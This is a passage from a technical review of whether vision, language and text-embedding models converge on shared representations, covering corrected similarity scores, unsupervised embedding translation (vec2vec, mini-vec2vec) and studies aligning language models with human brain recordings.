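where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The matrix XᵀY relates every coordinate of one model to every coordinate of the other. If the models are unrelated, each entry should be zero apart from chance deviations. But the formula squares these deviations, so they add up instead of cancelling out, and wider layers have more of them. For pure noise with d dimensions in each model, the expected score works out at roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, this is 0.43 for 768 dimensions and 0.8 for 4,096. Real embeddings vary mostly along a smaller number of directions, so their baseline is lower, but it also rises with width. The baseline of the mutual nearest-neighbour score depends only on k and n.

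Nobody knows in advance which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so Huh and colleagues, like many others, compared every pair of layers and reported the highest score. More layers can therefore raise the score by chance. A vision model with 12 layers and a language model with 32 have 384 pairs. If the language model has 80 layers, there are 960 pairs, and the highest of 960 chance scores is usually higher than the highest of 384.

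Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that each picture goes with a random one. They apply the same shuffle to every layer, score all the layer pairs and record the highest score. In their simulations they did this 200 times, which shows how well the best pair of layers does when the two sets of inputs are unrelated. The threshold t is roughly the value that only 5 per cent of these results exceed. The corrected score is

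s′ = max( (s − t) / (1 − t), 0 )

After correction, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if the threshold is 0.5, but 0.56 if the threshold is 0.1. A perfect score stays at 1. The shuffled data must go through the same search for the best layers as the real data. When Gröger and colleagues instead corrected each pair of layers separately and then took the highest result, the score still rose with the number of layers.

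They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 pictures and captions. It lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which measures how badly two sets of points fit after the best rotation, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The mutual nearest-neighbour score barely changed, and its correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. They found the same contrast between the measures when comparing video models with language models, if the video models were large enough.

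A version of CKA that responds only to small distances showed no alignment after the correction. The models therefore seem to place the same items near each other, but not at the same distances. Gröger and colleagues' revised claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, is that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

This is good evidence that much of the earlier trend in global scores came from model size, but weaker evidence that there is no global convergence at all. Correlations of 0.39 and 0.45 are above zero, and Gröger and colleagues say there is no true scale of similarity to check a corrected score against.

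### From a thousand pictures to fifteen million

The neighbourhoods in these tests are broader than the term suggests. In a set of 1,024 varied pictures, the closest match to a photograph of a car may just be another vehicle, so two models may share that match simply because the set contains nothing closer.

Koepke and colleagues kept the same 1,024 pictures as queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections, first one million items from Wikipedia and then 15 million from the web. With a million items, the average cosine similarity between a picture and its nearest neighbour in DINOv2 rose from 0.80 to 0.91. But DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA shared fewer neighbours as the collection grew. Between 1,024 and 15 million items, their score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with k = 1. Many of the remaining matches were near-duplicates that the filtering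 had missed, such as the same photograph cropped slightly differently.

For example, given a photograph of a car and enough pictures to compare it with, the vision model may find another car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. Both matches are sensible, but they are different items.

Some decline was to be expected, since being among the ten closest of 15 million is a much stricter condition than being among the ten closest of 1,024. But when Koepke and colleagues compared two vision models or two language models in the same large collections, the scores stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. Vision and language models therefore lack a fine-grained agreement that is possible at this scale.

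The score across pictures and text stays stable if k, the number of nearest neighbours compared, is kept at one per cent of the collection as it grows. In a collection of 15 million items, that is 150,000 neighbours. Two models that share many of these neighbours may both place a picture of a car near other cars but differ in which cars they place closest to it.

The trend with capability also depends on the choice of k. Among a million items, better language models no longer agreed more with DINOv2 when k was 10, but they did when k was one per cent of the items. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models, including recent ones, on the original 1,024 items. They used the older models' trend line to predict agreement with the vision models for newer models that beat the best older ones. When capability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge, agreement had levelled off,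 so these predictions were less accurate than guessing the newer models' average each time. When it was measured by the text-prediction and common-sense benchmarks that Huh and colleagues had used, the old trend partly continued. The vision models stayed the same, so better ones might raise agreement again.

The gap may also exist because captions leave too much out. Koepke and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into categories, by having an AI model write captions of up to 500 words. Agreement with vision models improved as captions got longer, but levelled off somewhere between 100 and 250 words. Over the whole collection, the RSA correlation between vision and language models was only 51 to 58 per cent of that between different vision models. It was highest, at 0.75, when they kept only the three main directions of variation in each model, and fell to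 0.55 when they included the rest.

They conclude that vision and language models agree on broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. However, within single ImageNet categories, the agreement between vision and language models was 77 to 85 per cent of the level among vision models, a higher share than for the collection as a whole. So the line between what the models share and what they don't probably doesn't fall neatly between categories and details. The collapse of the nearest-neighbour score doesn't depend on where that line falls.

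Koepke and colleagues also varied the number of captions per picture. In the original test, each picture has one caption, although many would suit it. With up to 11 captions for each picture, or 12 pictures for each caption, the score dropped again. They attribute this drop to the measure, because a picture's closest match is now often another picture with the same caption, and the score doesn't count such matches properly.

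They describe images and text as having different Umwelten, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the world as a particular species perceives it. More generally, the Umwelt Representation Hypothesis holds that systems align only to the extent that they develop under shared constraints.

### Who is near whom, and how near

You et al. think that Gröger et al. changed two things at once when they compared similarity measures. The nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while CKA and similar measures are global and use them. If one kind of measure still shows similarity after the correction and the other doesn't, the reason could be either the scale or the use of distances.

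To separate the two, they needed a global measure that ignores distances. They chose the minimum spanning tree, which connects all the items with the smallest possible total length of links. A tree for 1,024 items has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that appear in both models' trees. In the four-word example, exchanging car and truck keeps the links from dog to wolf and from car to truck but changes the third link, which joins an animal to a vehicle, so the score is two thirds.

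You and colleagues used the same 204 pairs of models and the same kind of correction. All the pairs had more tree links in common than chance would explain, and the overlap generally grew with the models' capability. They then gave each shared link a weight that depends on how well the models agree about its length:

w = exp( −|log D(i, j) − log E(i, j)| / τ )

D and E are the distances in the two models, each divided by one of that model's large distances to put them on the same scale. A smaller τ requires closer agreement. If the two distances differ by 10 per cent, the link counts for 0.91 when τ is 1, 0.39 when τ is 0.1 and almost nothing when τ is 0.01.

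| Required agreement on distance | Share of the neighbour score that remains | Share of the tree score that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| τ = 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| τ = 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| τ = 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The local and global scores fall together, which suggests that the distinction between relations and distances matters more than the one between local and global. The drop at τ = 0.01 means less than it appears to, because at that setting a mismatch of 0.7 per cent already halves a link's weight. The values in the middle of the table are roughly what one would expect if the distances between shared neighbours typically differed by 10 to 20 per cent. You et al. put more weight on the finding that the rise in similarity with model capability flattened out as they required closer agreement on distances.

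Their tree may also be less global than they suggest. Unless there are ties, a minimum spanning tree includes the link between each item and its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are nearest-neighbour links. That would help explain why the tree score and the neighbour score had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs.

The three groups describe the same overlap between vision and language differently. Gröger and colleagues call it local, You and colleagues say it extends to the global structure if one ignores distances, and Koepke and colleagues call it coarse. The last description seems the best supported, because only Koepke and colleagues looked at anything finer than the closest one per cent of items (ten neighbours out of 1,024). You and colleagues used the same 1,024 items, so this limit applies to their tree as well.

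None of the three finds that vision and language models share a geometry in the strict sense of having matching distances. Both kinds of model place lighthouses far from dogs, but they don't closely match in which lighthouses they place nearest each other.

### Translation without paired data

Models of the same kind agree much better, and text encoders offer a harder test of how much they share. A text encoder turns each passage into a single vector, giving similar vectors to passages with similar meanings. All the scores so far rely on paired data, meaning the researcher knows which picture goes with which caption. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested text encoders without paired data in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*.

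The Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis applies to networks with the same kind of input and the same training objective, but different data and architectures. According to this hypothesis, such networks converge on a common space, and one can learn to translate between their representations without knowing which vectors correspond. It covers fewer networks than the original Platonic Representation Hypothesis but makes a stronger claim about them.

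The task resembles the one Goldstone and Rogosky gave their matching algorithm, except that the two sides have no items in common. Jha and colleagues used one model to encode one million passages from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries with answers from Wikipedia, and the other to encode a different million. No vector on one side has an exact counterpart on the other, so the method has to find a rule that also works for new texts.

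Their method, vec2vec, consists of several small networks. An input adapter for each encoder, A₁ or A₂, converts that encoder's vectors into a shared latent space. A network T, which both encoders use, processes the result. An output adapter, B₁ or B₂, converts it back into the space of one of the encoders. A vector x from the first encoder can therefore take two routes:

translation: F₁(x) = B₂(T(A₁(x)))  and  reconstruction: R₁(x) = B₁(T(A₁(x)))

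Vectors from the second encoder enter through A₂ and have the same two routes, with the encoders' roles swapped. Training adjusts all these networks together to reduce four losses.

The adversarial loss comes from networks called discriminators, which learn to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, while the translator learns to produce vectors they cannot distinguish. Other discriminators do the same in the latent space, where the goal is to make vectors from the two encoders impossible to tell apart. This loss makes the translated vectors resemble real ones as a group, but it does not ensure that each text's vector is in the right position.

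The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between x and R₁(x), so it keeps the adapters from discarding information. The cycle-consistency loss is the squared distance between x and the result of translating x into the other space and back.

A translator could satisfy these three losses and still be wrong. If there are about as many texts about dogs as about cars, it could send every dog text to a car vector and every car text to a dog vector. The results would look like real vectors, and translating back would undo the swap. The fourth loss is meant to prevent this by penalising differences between the dot products of pairs of vectors before and after translation. Dog and car vectors have different distances to the other vectors, so swapping them would change many of the dot products. The loss only works if the space has no symmetry like that of the rectangle of four words.

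### What vec2vec could and could not match

Jha and colleagues tested the translators on new passages from Natural Questions, with 8,192 candidates at a time. Guessing would rank the correct match about 4,096th on average. They also tried skipping translation and looking for the closest vector in the other encoder's space, as if the coordinates already corresponded.

The main comparison involved five encoders built on three backbones (pretrained networks that developers adapt into encoders). GTE, E5 and Stella use BERT, a language model from 2018. GTR uses T5, and Granite uses RoBERTa. The table gives the range of top-1 accuracies across all directions of translation.

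| Test | Different backbones, translated | Different backbones, untranslated | Both BERT, translated | Both BERT, untranslated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.82–1.00 | 0.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Medical records | 0.01–0.60 | 0.00 | 0.46–1.00 | 0.59–1.00 |

For models with different backbones, the mean rank of the correct vector on Natural Questions was between 1.02 and 2.88 out of 8,192, although the translators had never seen a matching pair. Standard matching algorithms did far worse, with mean ranks in the thousands, even though Jha and colleagues gave them the vectors of the same texts in both spaces.

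The BERT-based encoders provide little evidence about models with different training histories, because their vectors already match almost perfectly without translation. Two networks that started from different random weights would not be expected to use the same coordinates, so these encoders presumably started from the same pretrained weights. For GTE and E5, translation made the match slightly worse, moving the mean rank from 1.00 to 5.19. Six of the study's 20 translation directions are between BERT-based encoders. The other 14 are evidence of convergence, but they involve only three backbones.

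Jha and colleagues then applied the translators to texts unlike those they had trained on. On 800 tweets, top-1 accuracy between different backbones was at least 0.80 in every direction except from GTR to E5, where it was 0.53. Accuracy dropped sharply on 8,192 medical records. Between GTR and E5 it was 0.01 in both directions, with mean ranks of 1,414 and 1,030.

Even then, the vectors translated from GTR to E5 had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 with the correct targets, but on average more than a thousand other records were closer to the translated vector than the correct one was. Medical records must therefore lie close together in that space, so a translated vector can be very similar to its target without identifying the right record.

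Results from the BERT-based encoders suggest that the translator causes at least part of this problem, though the encoders might also arrange medical records differently. Matching untranslated vectors between GTE and E5 identifies the right medical record 98 per cent of the time, so these two encoders agree closely on the records. After translation, the figure falls to 54 per cent. The translator has lost distinctions that both encoders make, and it may well do the same for encoders with different backbones.

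Jha and colleagues also tested whether translated vectors preserve a text's topic. They embedded topic labels with the second encoder and looked for the labels closest to each translated vector. For the tweets, this worked about as well as using a single encoder for both texts and labels. For the medical records, they counted a success if any of the ten closest disease descriptions, out of 2,673, was correct. The success rate was 9 to 36 per cent between encoders with different backbones, compared with 76 to 100 per cent for a single encoder. In two directions, translated vectors did no better than untranslated ones. Jha and colleagues take the results on medical records as evidence of a universal representation, but these figures support a more modest claim, that translation preserves topics common in the training text well but specialised ones poorly.

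They also tried CLIP, which learned from images paired with captions. Translating its text vectors gave top-1 accuracies between 0.00 and 0.72. With a translator from Granite to CLIP, they could also search for pictures using a text-only encoder. The right picture was among the top 16 of 5,000 in 23 per cent of searches, compared with 75 per cent for CLIP itself and 0.3 per cent for guessing. But CLIP's training had already aligned its text vectors with its picture vectors, so text and images did not converge independently here.

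The method is also unreliable. Only three of 15 training runs reached 80 per cent top-1 accuracy for encoders with different backbones, compared with 14 of 15 for related encoders. For the main results, Jha and colleagues used the best of several runs. Removing the distance-preserving loss, the cycle-consistency loss or the latent-space discriminators reduced top-1 accuracy for GTE-to-GTR translation from 0.91 to zero. Skipping the tuning of the training settings had the same effect, so these failures may be due as much to the instability of adversarial training as to the need for each component.

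### A translation that is almost a rotation

vec2vec uses nonlinear adapters, so its success is weaker evidence of a shared geometry than success with a rotation would be. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) replaced the adversarial training with a method that comes close to a rotation.

The procedure first subtracts the mean from each set of vectors and scales every vector to length 1. It then groups each set into 20 clusters and calculates the cosine similarity between every pair of cluster centres within a set. Since the two sets contain different texts, the clusters serve as landmarks that should exist in both, such as a group of texts about sport or about films. The next step is to find the matching π that makes the two tables of similarities, S and S′, agree best:

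π = argmax Σ S(i, j) · S′(π(i), π(j))

This uses only distances within each system and takes seconds with 20 clusters. A single matching is often partly wrong, so Dar repeats the clustering and matching 30 times and combines the results.

Each text can now be described by its similarities to the matched cluster centres, and these descriptions can be compared across the two spaces. For each text in the first set, the procedure finds the 50 texts in the second set with the most similar descriptions and uses the average of their vectors in place of the missing counterpart. Procrustes analysis then finds the rotation or reflection that best maps the first set onto these averages.

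The first map is rough, so the procedure refines it. It maps a sample of texts, finds their nearest neighbours in the second space, averages those neighbours and fits a new map. It typically does this 50 to 100 times, then makes one correction based on 500 clusters. Each update averages the old map with the new one, so the final map is linear but not exactly a rotation.

Dar used 60,000 passages from Natural Questions and kept 8,192 of them for testing. The top-1 accuracy was between 0.96 and 1.00 for all 20 directions, and the mean rank was never above 1.10. Accuracy between GTR and E5 was 0.98 in one direction and 0.96 in the other, compared with 0.84 and 0.82 for vec2vec. A run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec needed between one and seven days on a graphics processor. The results hardly varied between runs, although translation between GTE and GTR needed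 30 clusters instead of 20, and even then its accuracy was occasionally only about 0.90.

This is the strongest evidence so far that separately developed models share a geometry, and it answers the doubt about vec2vec's nonlinear adapters. It also shows that the arrangement of ordinary English texts has no symmetry that would make the correct matching ambiguous, as Roads and Love's work on smaller sets of concepts had suggested. Others have since applied the procedure to brain responses.

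The two geometries still differ. After the final correction, the average cosine similarity between a mapped vector and its true target was between 0.49 and 0.71, depending on the encoders, or angles of roughly 45 to 60 degrees. The true target is still usually the nearest candidate because unrelated vectors in a space of 768 dimensions are usually close to perpendicular. A top-1 accuracy of 0.99 means that the correct text was the closest of the 8,192 candidates 99% of the time, but distances in the two spaces can still differ considerably. With more candidates, or candidates as similar to one another as medical records are, the accuracy could be much lower. Dar reports results only for Natural Questions, so we don't know whether the linear map would handle medical records better than vec2vec did.

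### Models that learned from the same people

All the models in these tests learned from things that people made. The text encoders learned from human writing, probably from many of the same websites. The vision models learned from photographs, and people tend to photograph things that interest them, usually with the main object in the middle. The original test used pictures and captions that Wikipedia's editors had paired. Koepke and colleagues therefore consider the agreement on broad categories an expected result of overlapping internet data.

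A shared geometry could therefore reflect the structure of the world, as Huh and colleagues suppose, or the way people divide it up and describe it. Comparing more models of the same kind will not separate these explanations, because both predict the same result. Across the tests, agreement is closest between text encoders, whose sources overlap most, and much coarser between language models and DINOv2, which was trained without captions. That the match depends so much on the kind of data hints that the structure of the world is not the only cause.

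On causal theories of meaning, the common source would be a reason to think that two encoders mean the same thing by "dog", because encoders that learned from the same writers have similar indirect links to dogs. Their shared geometry is a by-product of that history, so it would not show that a system with a different history, such as a person who learned about dogs by living with one, would arrive at the same geometry.

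## Comparing language models directly with human brain recordings

A human brain is a stricter test of shared geometry than another network trained on text, because people learn about dogs by meeting them as well as by hearing and reading about them. Brains are also much harder to measure, since electrodes usually cover only a small part of the cortex and fMRI blurs together what a person heard over several seconds. Even so, many experiments have found that a language model's embeddings can predict brain responses to the same words. Researchers disagree about why these predictions work and how much they depend on meaning.

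### Predicting the response to a new word

In *Alignment of brain embeddings and artificial contextual embeddings in natural language*, Goldstein, Grinstein-Dabush and colleagues (2024) studied three people with epilepsy who had electrodes on the surface of the brain for medical monitoring. The patients listened to a 30-minute podcast. The researchers analyzed recordings from 81 electrodes over the inferior frontal gyrus, a region important for language, with 41 in the first patient, 14 in the second and 26 in the third. They pooled the electrodes across patients and represented the activity around each word as a vector of 81 numbers.

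The embeddings came from the final layer of GPT-2. In the main analysis, they recorded the network's state after it had processed all the preceding words but not yet the word itself. Including the word gave similar results. They compressed each embedding from 1,600 dimensions to 50 and fitted a linear map

b = Wg + c

where g is the compressed embedding and b is the predicted brain response. They fitted a separate map for each time offset, from four seconds before the start of the word to four seconds after it.

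The podcast repeats many words, but Goldstein and colleagues kept only one occurrence of each, which left 1,100 words. They divided these into ten consecutive stretches of 110, fitted the map on nine and tested it on the tenth. If "monkey" had appeared in both sets, the map could have reproduced the brain response it was fitted to, because GPT-2's embeddings of a word are similar across contexts. When "monkey" is only in the test set, the map has to predict the response from how "monkey" relates to other words, such as "law", "judge" and "nonhuman".

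The predicted responses correlated with the real ones in all three patients, most strongly about 200 milliseconds after the word began. When Goldstein and colleagues paired the test words with the wrong embeddings, the correlation fell to about zero. They also found no significant correlation in the precentral gyrus, a neighbouring region they used as a control. They got similar results when they ran GPT-2 separately on each stretch, so that no context could leak from the fitting words into the test words.

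Prediction was better than chance 700 milliseconds before the word began. Goldstein and colleagues take this as a sign that the brain anticipates upcoming words, but the embedding also summarises the preceding words, and the brain was still responding to those.

A map could predict responses to new words fairly well by reusing the response it had learned for a similar word, such as "baboon" for "monkey". To test for this, Goldstein and colleagues replaced each test word's embedding with that of the most similar word used to fit the map. The predictions became significantly worse, so the map had captured more than rough similarity. GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector whatever its context, also predicted responses to new words, but less well. With GloVe, the substitution made no significant difference. A set of 75 grammatical and spelling features, such as part of speech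 and suffix, showed the same pattern as GloVe.

Replacing GPT-2's embedding of "monkey" with one from elsewhere in the podcast is a good control, but it also removes the context of the original sentence, which the embedding reflects. Part of the drop may therefore come from losing that context, and not from the difference in meaning between monkeys and baboons.

Goldstein and colleagues also did the reverse, using a small neural network to predict GPT-2's embedding from the brain response. They scored the predictions by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a matching word and response come out closer than a mismatched pair, so guessing scores 0.5. The three patients scored 0.60, 0.65 and 0.67, and the pooled data 0.70. With 110 candidate words, a score of 0.70 means the correct word has a mean rank of about 34, compared with 55.5 for guessing. The decoder therefore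 narrows down the candidates but rarely identifies the word.

A linear map can succeed even when every word has a different nearest neighbour in the two spaces, as the shrunken four-word arrangement showed. Goldstein and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that the two spaces have common geometric patterns because a linear map can only reweight features and cannot reshape the geometry. Predicting left-out words shows that directions in one space correspond to directions in the other, but the distances can still differ. They themselves say that the two geometries are similar but certainly not identical.

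### Retrieving words with a rotation

A rotation can't stretch the space, so it gives a more direct test of geometry. Li and colleagues compared regression, RSA and Procrustes analysis on fMRI recordings from eight people who read *Harry Potter* text and 19 who listened to stories. They used 14 language models from the BERT, GPT-2 and OPT families, ranging from 4.4 million to 30 billion parameters. All three methods showed that larger models were more similar to the brain recordings, in every family and both datasets.

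At best, the right word was among the ten nearest candidates about 25 per cent of the time. Random guessing from the 1,291 words in *Harry Potter* would succeed 0.8 per cent of the time, and fastText, another method with one fixed vector per word, reached 6.4 per cent. With 30 candidates, the best models found the right word slightly more than 40 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for fastText on *Harry Potter*. These scores are far below the near-perfect retrieval between text encoders, but noise in the scans would keep them low even if the geometries matched.

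The language models' advantage over fastText may have little to do with geometry. Their vectors reflect the sentences around each word, so words that occur close together in the story share some context. Such words also have similar brain vectors because of the smoothing over time. The test words were different from the fitting words, but a test word could still come right after a fitting word in the story. Context could then be enough to match the test word to the right part of the story, even if the model doesn't represent the word as the brain does.

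### Scores from timing and position

*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) showed how large such effects can be. It reanalysed three sets of recordings that *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf and colleagues, 2021) had used to compare 43 models. In the 2021 comparison, GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, performed best, and on one dataset it appeared to explain all the variation that wasn't due to noise. Many researchers took this as evidence that the brain, like GPT-2, is optimised to predict the next word.

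The earlier analyses assigned individual scans to the fitting and test sets at random. Blood flow changes slowly, so a scan resembles the ones just before and after it. If the third sentence of a passage is in the test set and the second and fourth are in the fitting set, a model can predict the response to the third by interpolating between the responses to its neighbours. This only requires vectors that are similar for neighbouring sentences and different for separate passages, as GPT2-XL's are, because neighbouring sentences share context.

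Feghhi and colleagues built a model with this property and nothing else. It gives every scan its own dimension, then blurs the values across neighbouring scans in the same passage. The model contains no information about the words, yet with random splits it predicted fMRI responses to short passages better than GPT2-XL did. To measure how much of a language model's success a simpler model M accounts for, they used

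Ω = [1 − (R²(M + LM) − R²(M)) / R²(LM)] × 100%

where R² is the share of variation in new data that a model explains. If the language model explains 4 per cent, M explains 3 per cent and the two together 4.5 per cent, Ω is 62.5 per cent. For the blurred-scan model, Ω was 82 per cent in the first passage experiment and 63 per cent in the second.

Keeping each passage entirely in one set removes this shortcut. It also reversed the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers. The early and late layers had been best with random splits, but the middle layers were best when whole passages were left out. Feghhi and colleagues then tested how much simple features could explain under the stricter split.

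| Recordings | People and material | Result when whole passages, sentences or stories are left out |
|---|---|---|
| fMRI, first passage experiment | 9 people, 384 sentences | Sentence length, sentence position and fixed word vectors account for 81% of GPT2-XL's success |
| fMRI, second passage experiment | 6 people, 243 sentences | The same features account for 90% |
| Electrodes | 5 people, 52 sentences of eight words | A word's position in the sentence accounts for 82% |
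| fMRI, stories | 5 people, 8 stories | GPT2-XL does no better than chance |

Adding vectors for word senses and sentence structure raised the passage figures to 90 and 98 per cent. Length and position alone also accounted for nearly all of an untrained GPT2-XL's success on the passages.

Word rate is another confound in speech. People say more words in some seconds than in others, and both brain activity and a model's summed vectors can vary with that rate. In a later analysis with tighter controls, word rate and fixed word vectors accounted for most of the variation in brain activity that transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, could explain.

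These results seriously weaken claims that brains and language models process language in the same way, but they weaken claims about shared meaning less. Fixed word vectors carry a lot of information about what words mean. In the first passage experiment, adding them to length and position raised the variation explained from 1.3 to 2.5 per cent, while GPT2-XL alone explained 3.2 per cent. Much of GPT2-XL's success in that experiment therefore seems to come from the meanings of individual words. In the second experiment, length and position already explained 3.1 per cent, and adding word vectors raised this only to 4.0 per cent. The passages also covered 24 topics, with several passages on each, so the topic alone may have been enough for some of the predictions.

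The result from Goldstein and colleagues holds up better, because they held out continuous stretches of the podcast for testing and found almost no effect with mismatched embeddings. However, their grammatical and spelling features did not include a word's position in its sentence, which was the strongest predictor of the electrode recordings that Feghhi and colleagues analysed.

### Middle layers and next-word prediction

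Feghhi and colleagues acknowledge that language models might have a bigger advantage over simple features in datasets with more recordings per person. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello, 2026) uses such a dataset, in which three people each listened to about 20 hours of podcast stories during fMRI. The researchers tested their encoding models on three further stories. They also used electrode recordings from nine people who heard a 30-minute podcast.

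Cheng and colleagues wanted to explain why the middle layers of a language model predict brain recordings best. If the similarity came from next-word prediction, the layers that predict the next word best should also predict the recordings best. They measured each layer's surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the actual next word. In all six models, surprisal fell from layer to layer and was lowest at the last, but the layers that best predicted the recordings were 40 to 70 per cent of the way through the model.

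Cheng and colleagues propose abstraction as an alternative explanation, meaning that the middle layers represent features that can't be read off the surface of the text. They used intrinsic dimension as an indicator of abstraction. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which a layer's vectors vary locally. A crumpled sheet of paper, for example, has an intrinsic dimension of two even though it occupies three-dimensional space. Earlier work had found that intrinsic dimension peaks in the layers where a language model builds up complex linguistic features, and Cheng and colleagues found that semantic information was easiest to extract near those layers.

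Across the layers of six language models and three speech models, a layer's intrinsic dimension had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how well the layer predicted fMRI responses and 0.43 with how well it predicted electrode recordings. The correlations for surprisal were −0.53 and 0.21; values near −1 would support the next-word account. In a joint analysis of the fMRI data, surprisal explained nothing beyond what intrinsic dimension explained. In the electrode data, surprisal still had an effect, about a quarter as large as that of intrinsic dimension. Across stages in the training of the language model Pythia 6.9b, intrinsic dimension had a correlation of 0.96 with how well the model predicted fMRI responses.

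High intrinsic dimension alone is not enough to predict brain responses well. Cheng and colleagues gave each word random features that carried no information about language, then increased the features' intrinsic dimension. The correlation with fMRI responses levelled off at about 0.04, whereas the best layers of the trained models exceeded 0.1 with a lower intrinsic dimension. The random features should still reflect when words occurred, so this comparison also suggests that word timing does not explain all of the models' success. Cheng and colleagues conclude that high dimension is a by-product of learning rich features, some of which help predict brain responses.

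The layer comparison is good evidence that how well a layer predicts brain activity doesn't depend on how close the layer is to producing the next word. It is weaker evidence about the training goal, because every layer came from a network trained to predict the next word, and that goal may have led the middle layers to form abstract features. Cheng and colleagues accept that next-word prediction is one task complex enough to require such features, though perhaps not the only one.

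*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) did not support this explanation in tests with Mandarin, English and French listeners. Neither surprisal nor intrinsic dimension reproduced the pattern in how well different layers predicted brain activity. The paper raises the possibility that the scores mostly reflect word meanings that stay stable from layer to layer, which would fit the results from Feghhi and colleagues.

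Two experiments changed the models instead of comparing their layers. Cheng and colleagues trained a layer of WavLM, a speech model, to predict fMRI responses better, and both its semantic content and its intrinsic dimension increased. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes models trained to predict brain activity poorly while still predicting text well. These models became worse at linguistic tasks, especially semantic and syntactic ones. The two results make it unlikely that timing and position explain the entire match between models and brains. They show that the brain and the model carry some of the same linguistic information, but a model could gain or lose that information even if the distances between its representations never matched those in the brain.

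### One concept in three formats

All these experiments used words, so the match might come from how the brain processes language rather than from the concepts the words express. In *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations using fMRI recordings from 17 people. The participants saw each of 180 concepts in a sentence, in a cloud of related words and next to a picture. The concepts ranged from "table" and "seafood" to "emotion" and "willingly".

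For each voxel, Ryskina and colleagues calculated the average response to every concept in each format, which gave three lists of 180 numbers. The voxel's semantic consistency is the average correlation between the lists:

C = ⅓ [r(S, P) + r(S, W) + r(P, W)]

Here S, P and W are the responses to sentences, pictures and word clouds. A voxel scores highly if, for example, it responds strongly to "bird" and weakly to "art" in all three formats. Consistent voxels clustered in three regions of the left hemisphere: one in the temporal lobe, one in the inferior frontal lobe and one on the underside of the brain near areas for high-level vision.

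Ryskina and colleagues then fitted encoding models with embeddings from 15 models, some of which handled both text and images. Across 360 brain areas, those with more consistent voxels were easier to predict. The correlation was 0.79 for sentences and 0.74 for word clouds, but only 0.17 for pictures, because the models also accurately predicted some visual areas that respond to images but do not respond consistently to concepts. The overall trends remained after an adjustment for noise, which was needed because consistent voxels could be less noisy and so easier for any model to predict.

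The region near the visual areas provides the clearest evidence. Its more consistent voxels were easier to predict (r = 0.33), but how strongly a voxel responded to language made almost no difference (r = 0.01). RSA also showed significant similarity between every model and all three regions, and the similarity was higher for models that could also use the pictures. Unlike Li and colleagues, Ryskina and colleagues found no clear trend with model size.

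The participants always saw the concept's name, in bold in the sentences and word clouds and as a label beside the pictures, and their task was to think about its meaning. A voxel could therefore respond consistently to the word "bird" without representing birds independently of language. This is a realistic possibility because the region near the visual areas is next to one that specialises in recognising written words. Pictures without labels would be a better test.

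### Who did what to whom

A sentence's meaning depends on its structure as well as its words. "The director films the cameraman" and "the cameraman films the director" contain the same words but describe different events. Most sentences in brain experiments differ in both words and structure, so a model can match brain recordings well by representing only the words.

In an fMRI experiment designed to separate the two, 30 people read 108 sentences four times each. The researchers wrote the sentences in six groups, each with its own core vocabulary, and varied them within each group by adding words, substituting words or swapping their roles. They used RSA to compare four kinds of model with the brain recordings, controlling for sentence length. The simplest averaged fixed word vectors and so ignored word order. The others were transformers, graphs of the relations between words, and a hybrid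 that kept a separate word vector for each role, such as the person acting or the thing acted on.

Over all 5,778 pairs of sentences, every model correlated positively with activity in the brain's language network, and transformers did no better than the average of the word vectors. The results were very different for the 918 pairs within the six groups:

| Model | RSA correlation with the language network, pairs with similar words |
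|---|---|
| Average of fixed word vectors | −0.204 |
| Transformers | −0.045 |
| Graph | 0.047 |
| Hybrid | 0.070 |

The transformers represented sentences with swapped roles as too similar, though less so than the simple average did. When all the pairs are analyzed together, differences in vocabulary obscure this error, much as the large difference between animals and vehicles obscured the swap of car and truck.

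The correlations are small even for the hybrid, so none of the models comes close to describing how the brain represents these sentences. The results also don't show that transformers lack information about structure, since the researchers used GPT-4, a transformer, to assign the roles for the hybrid, and two early layers of Llama 3, another transformer, had slightly positive correlations. The failure is in the overall distances between sentence embeddings, which depend too little on roles. That is still a serious mismatch for the question of whether model and brain share a geometry of sentence meanings, and the good scores in other experiments would not have revealed it.

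### Equal predictions from different dimensions

Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, found a similar discrepancy when they looked at separate aspects of word meaning. They used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that neural activity produces, to record the brain activity of a Mandarin speaker telling eight stories. They later played the stories to 22 listeners and recorded their brain activity in the same way.

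Twenty other people and five language models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated the stories' 766 nouns and verbs on ten dimensions, including space, time, animacy, emotion and socialness. Hong and colleagues first estimated which part of the speaker's brain activity varied with each dimension. They then used that part to predict the listeners' activity, after accounting for the sound of the speech. The link this finds between the two brains is meant to reflect meaning that the speaker and listener share.

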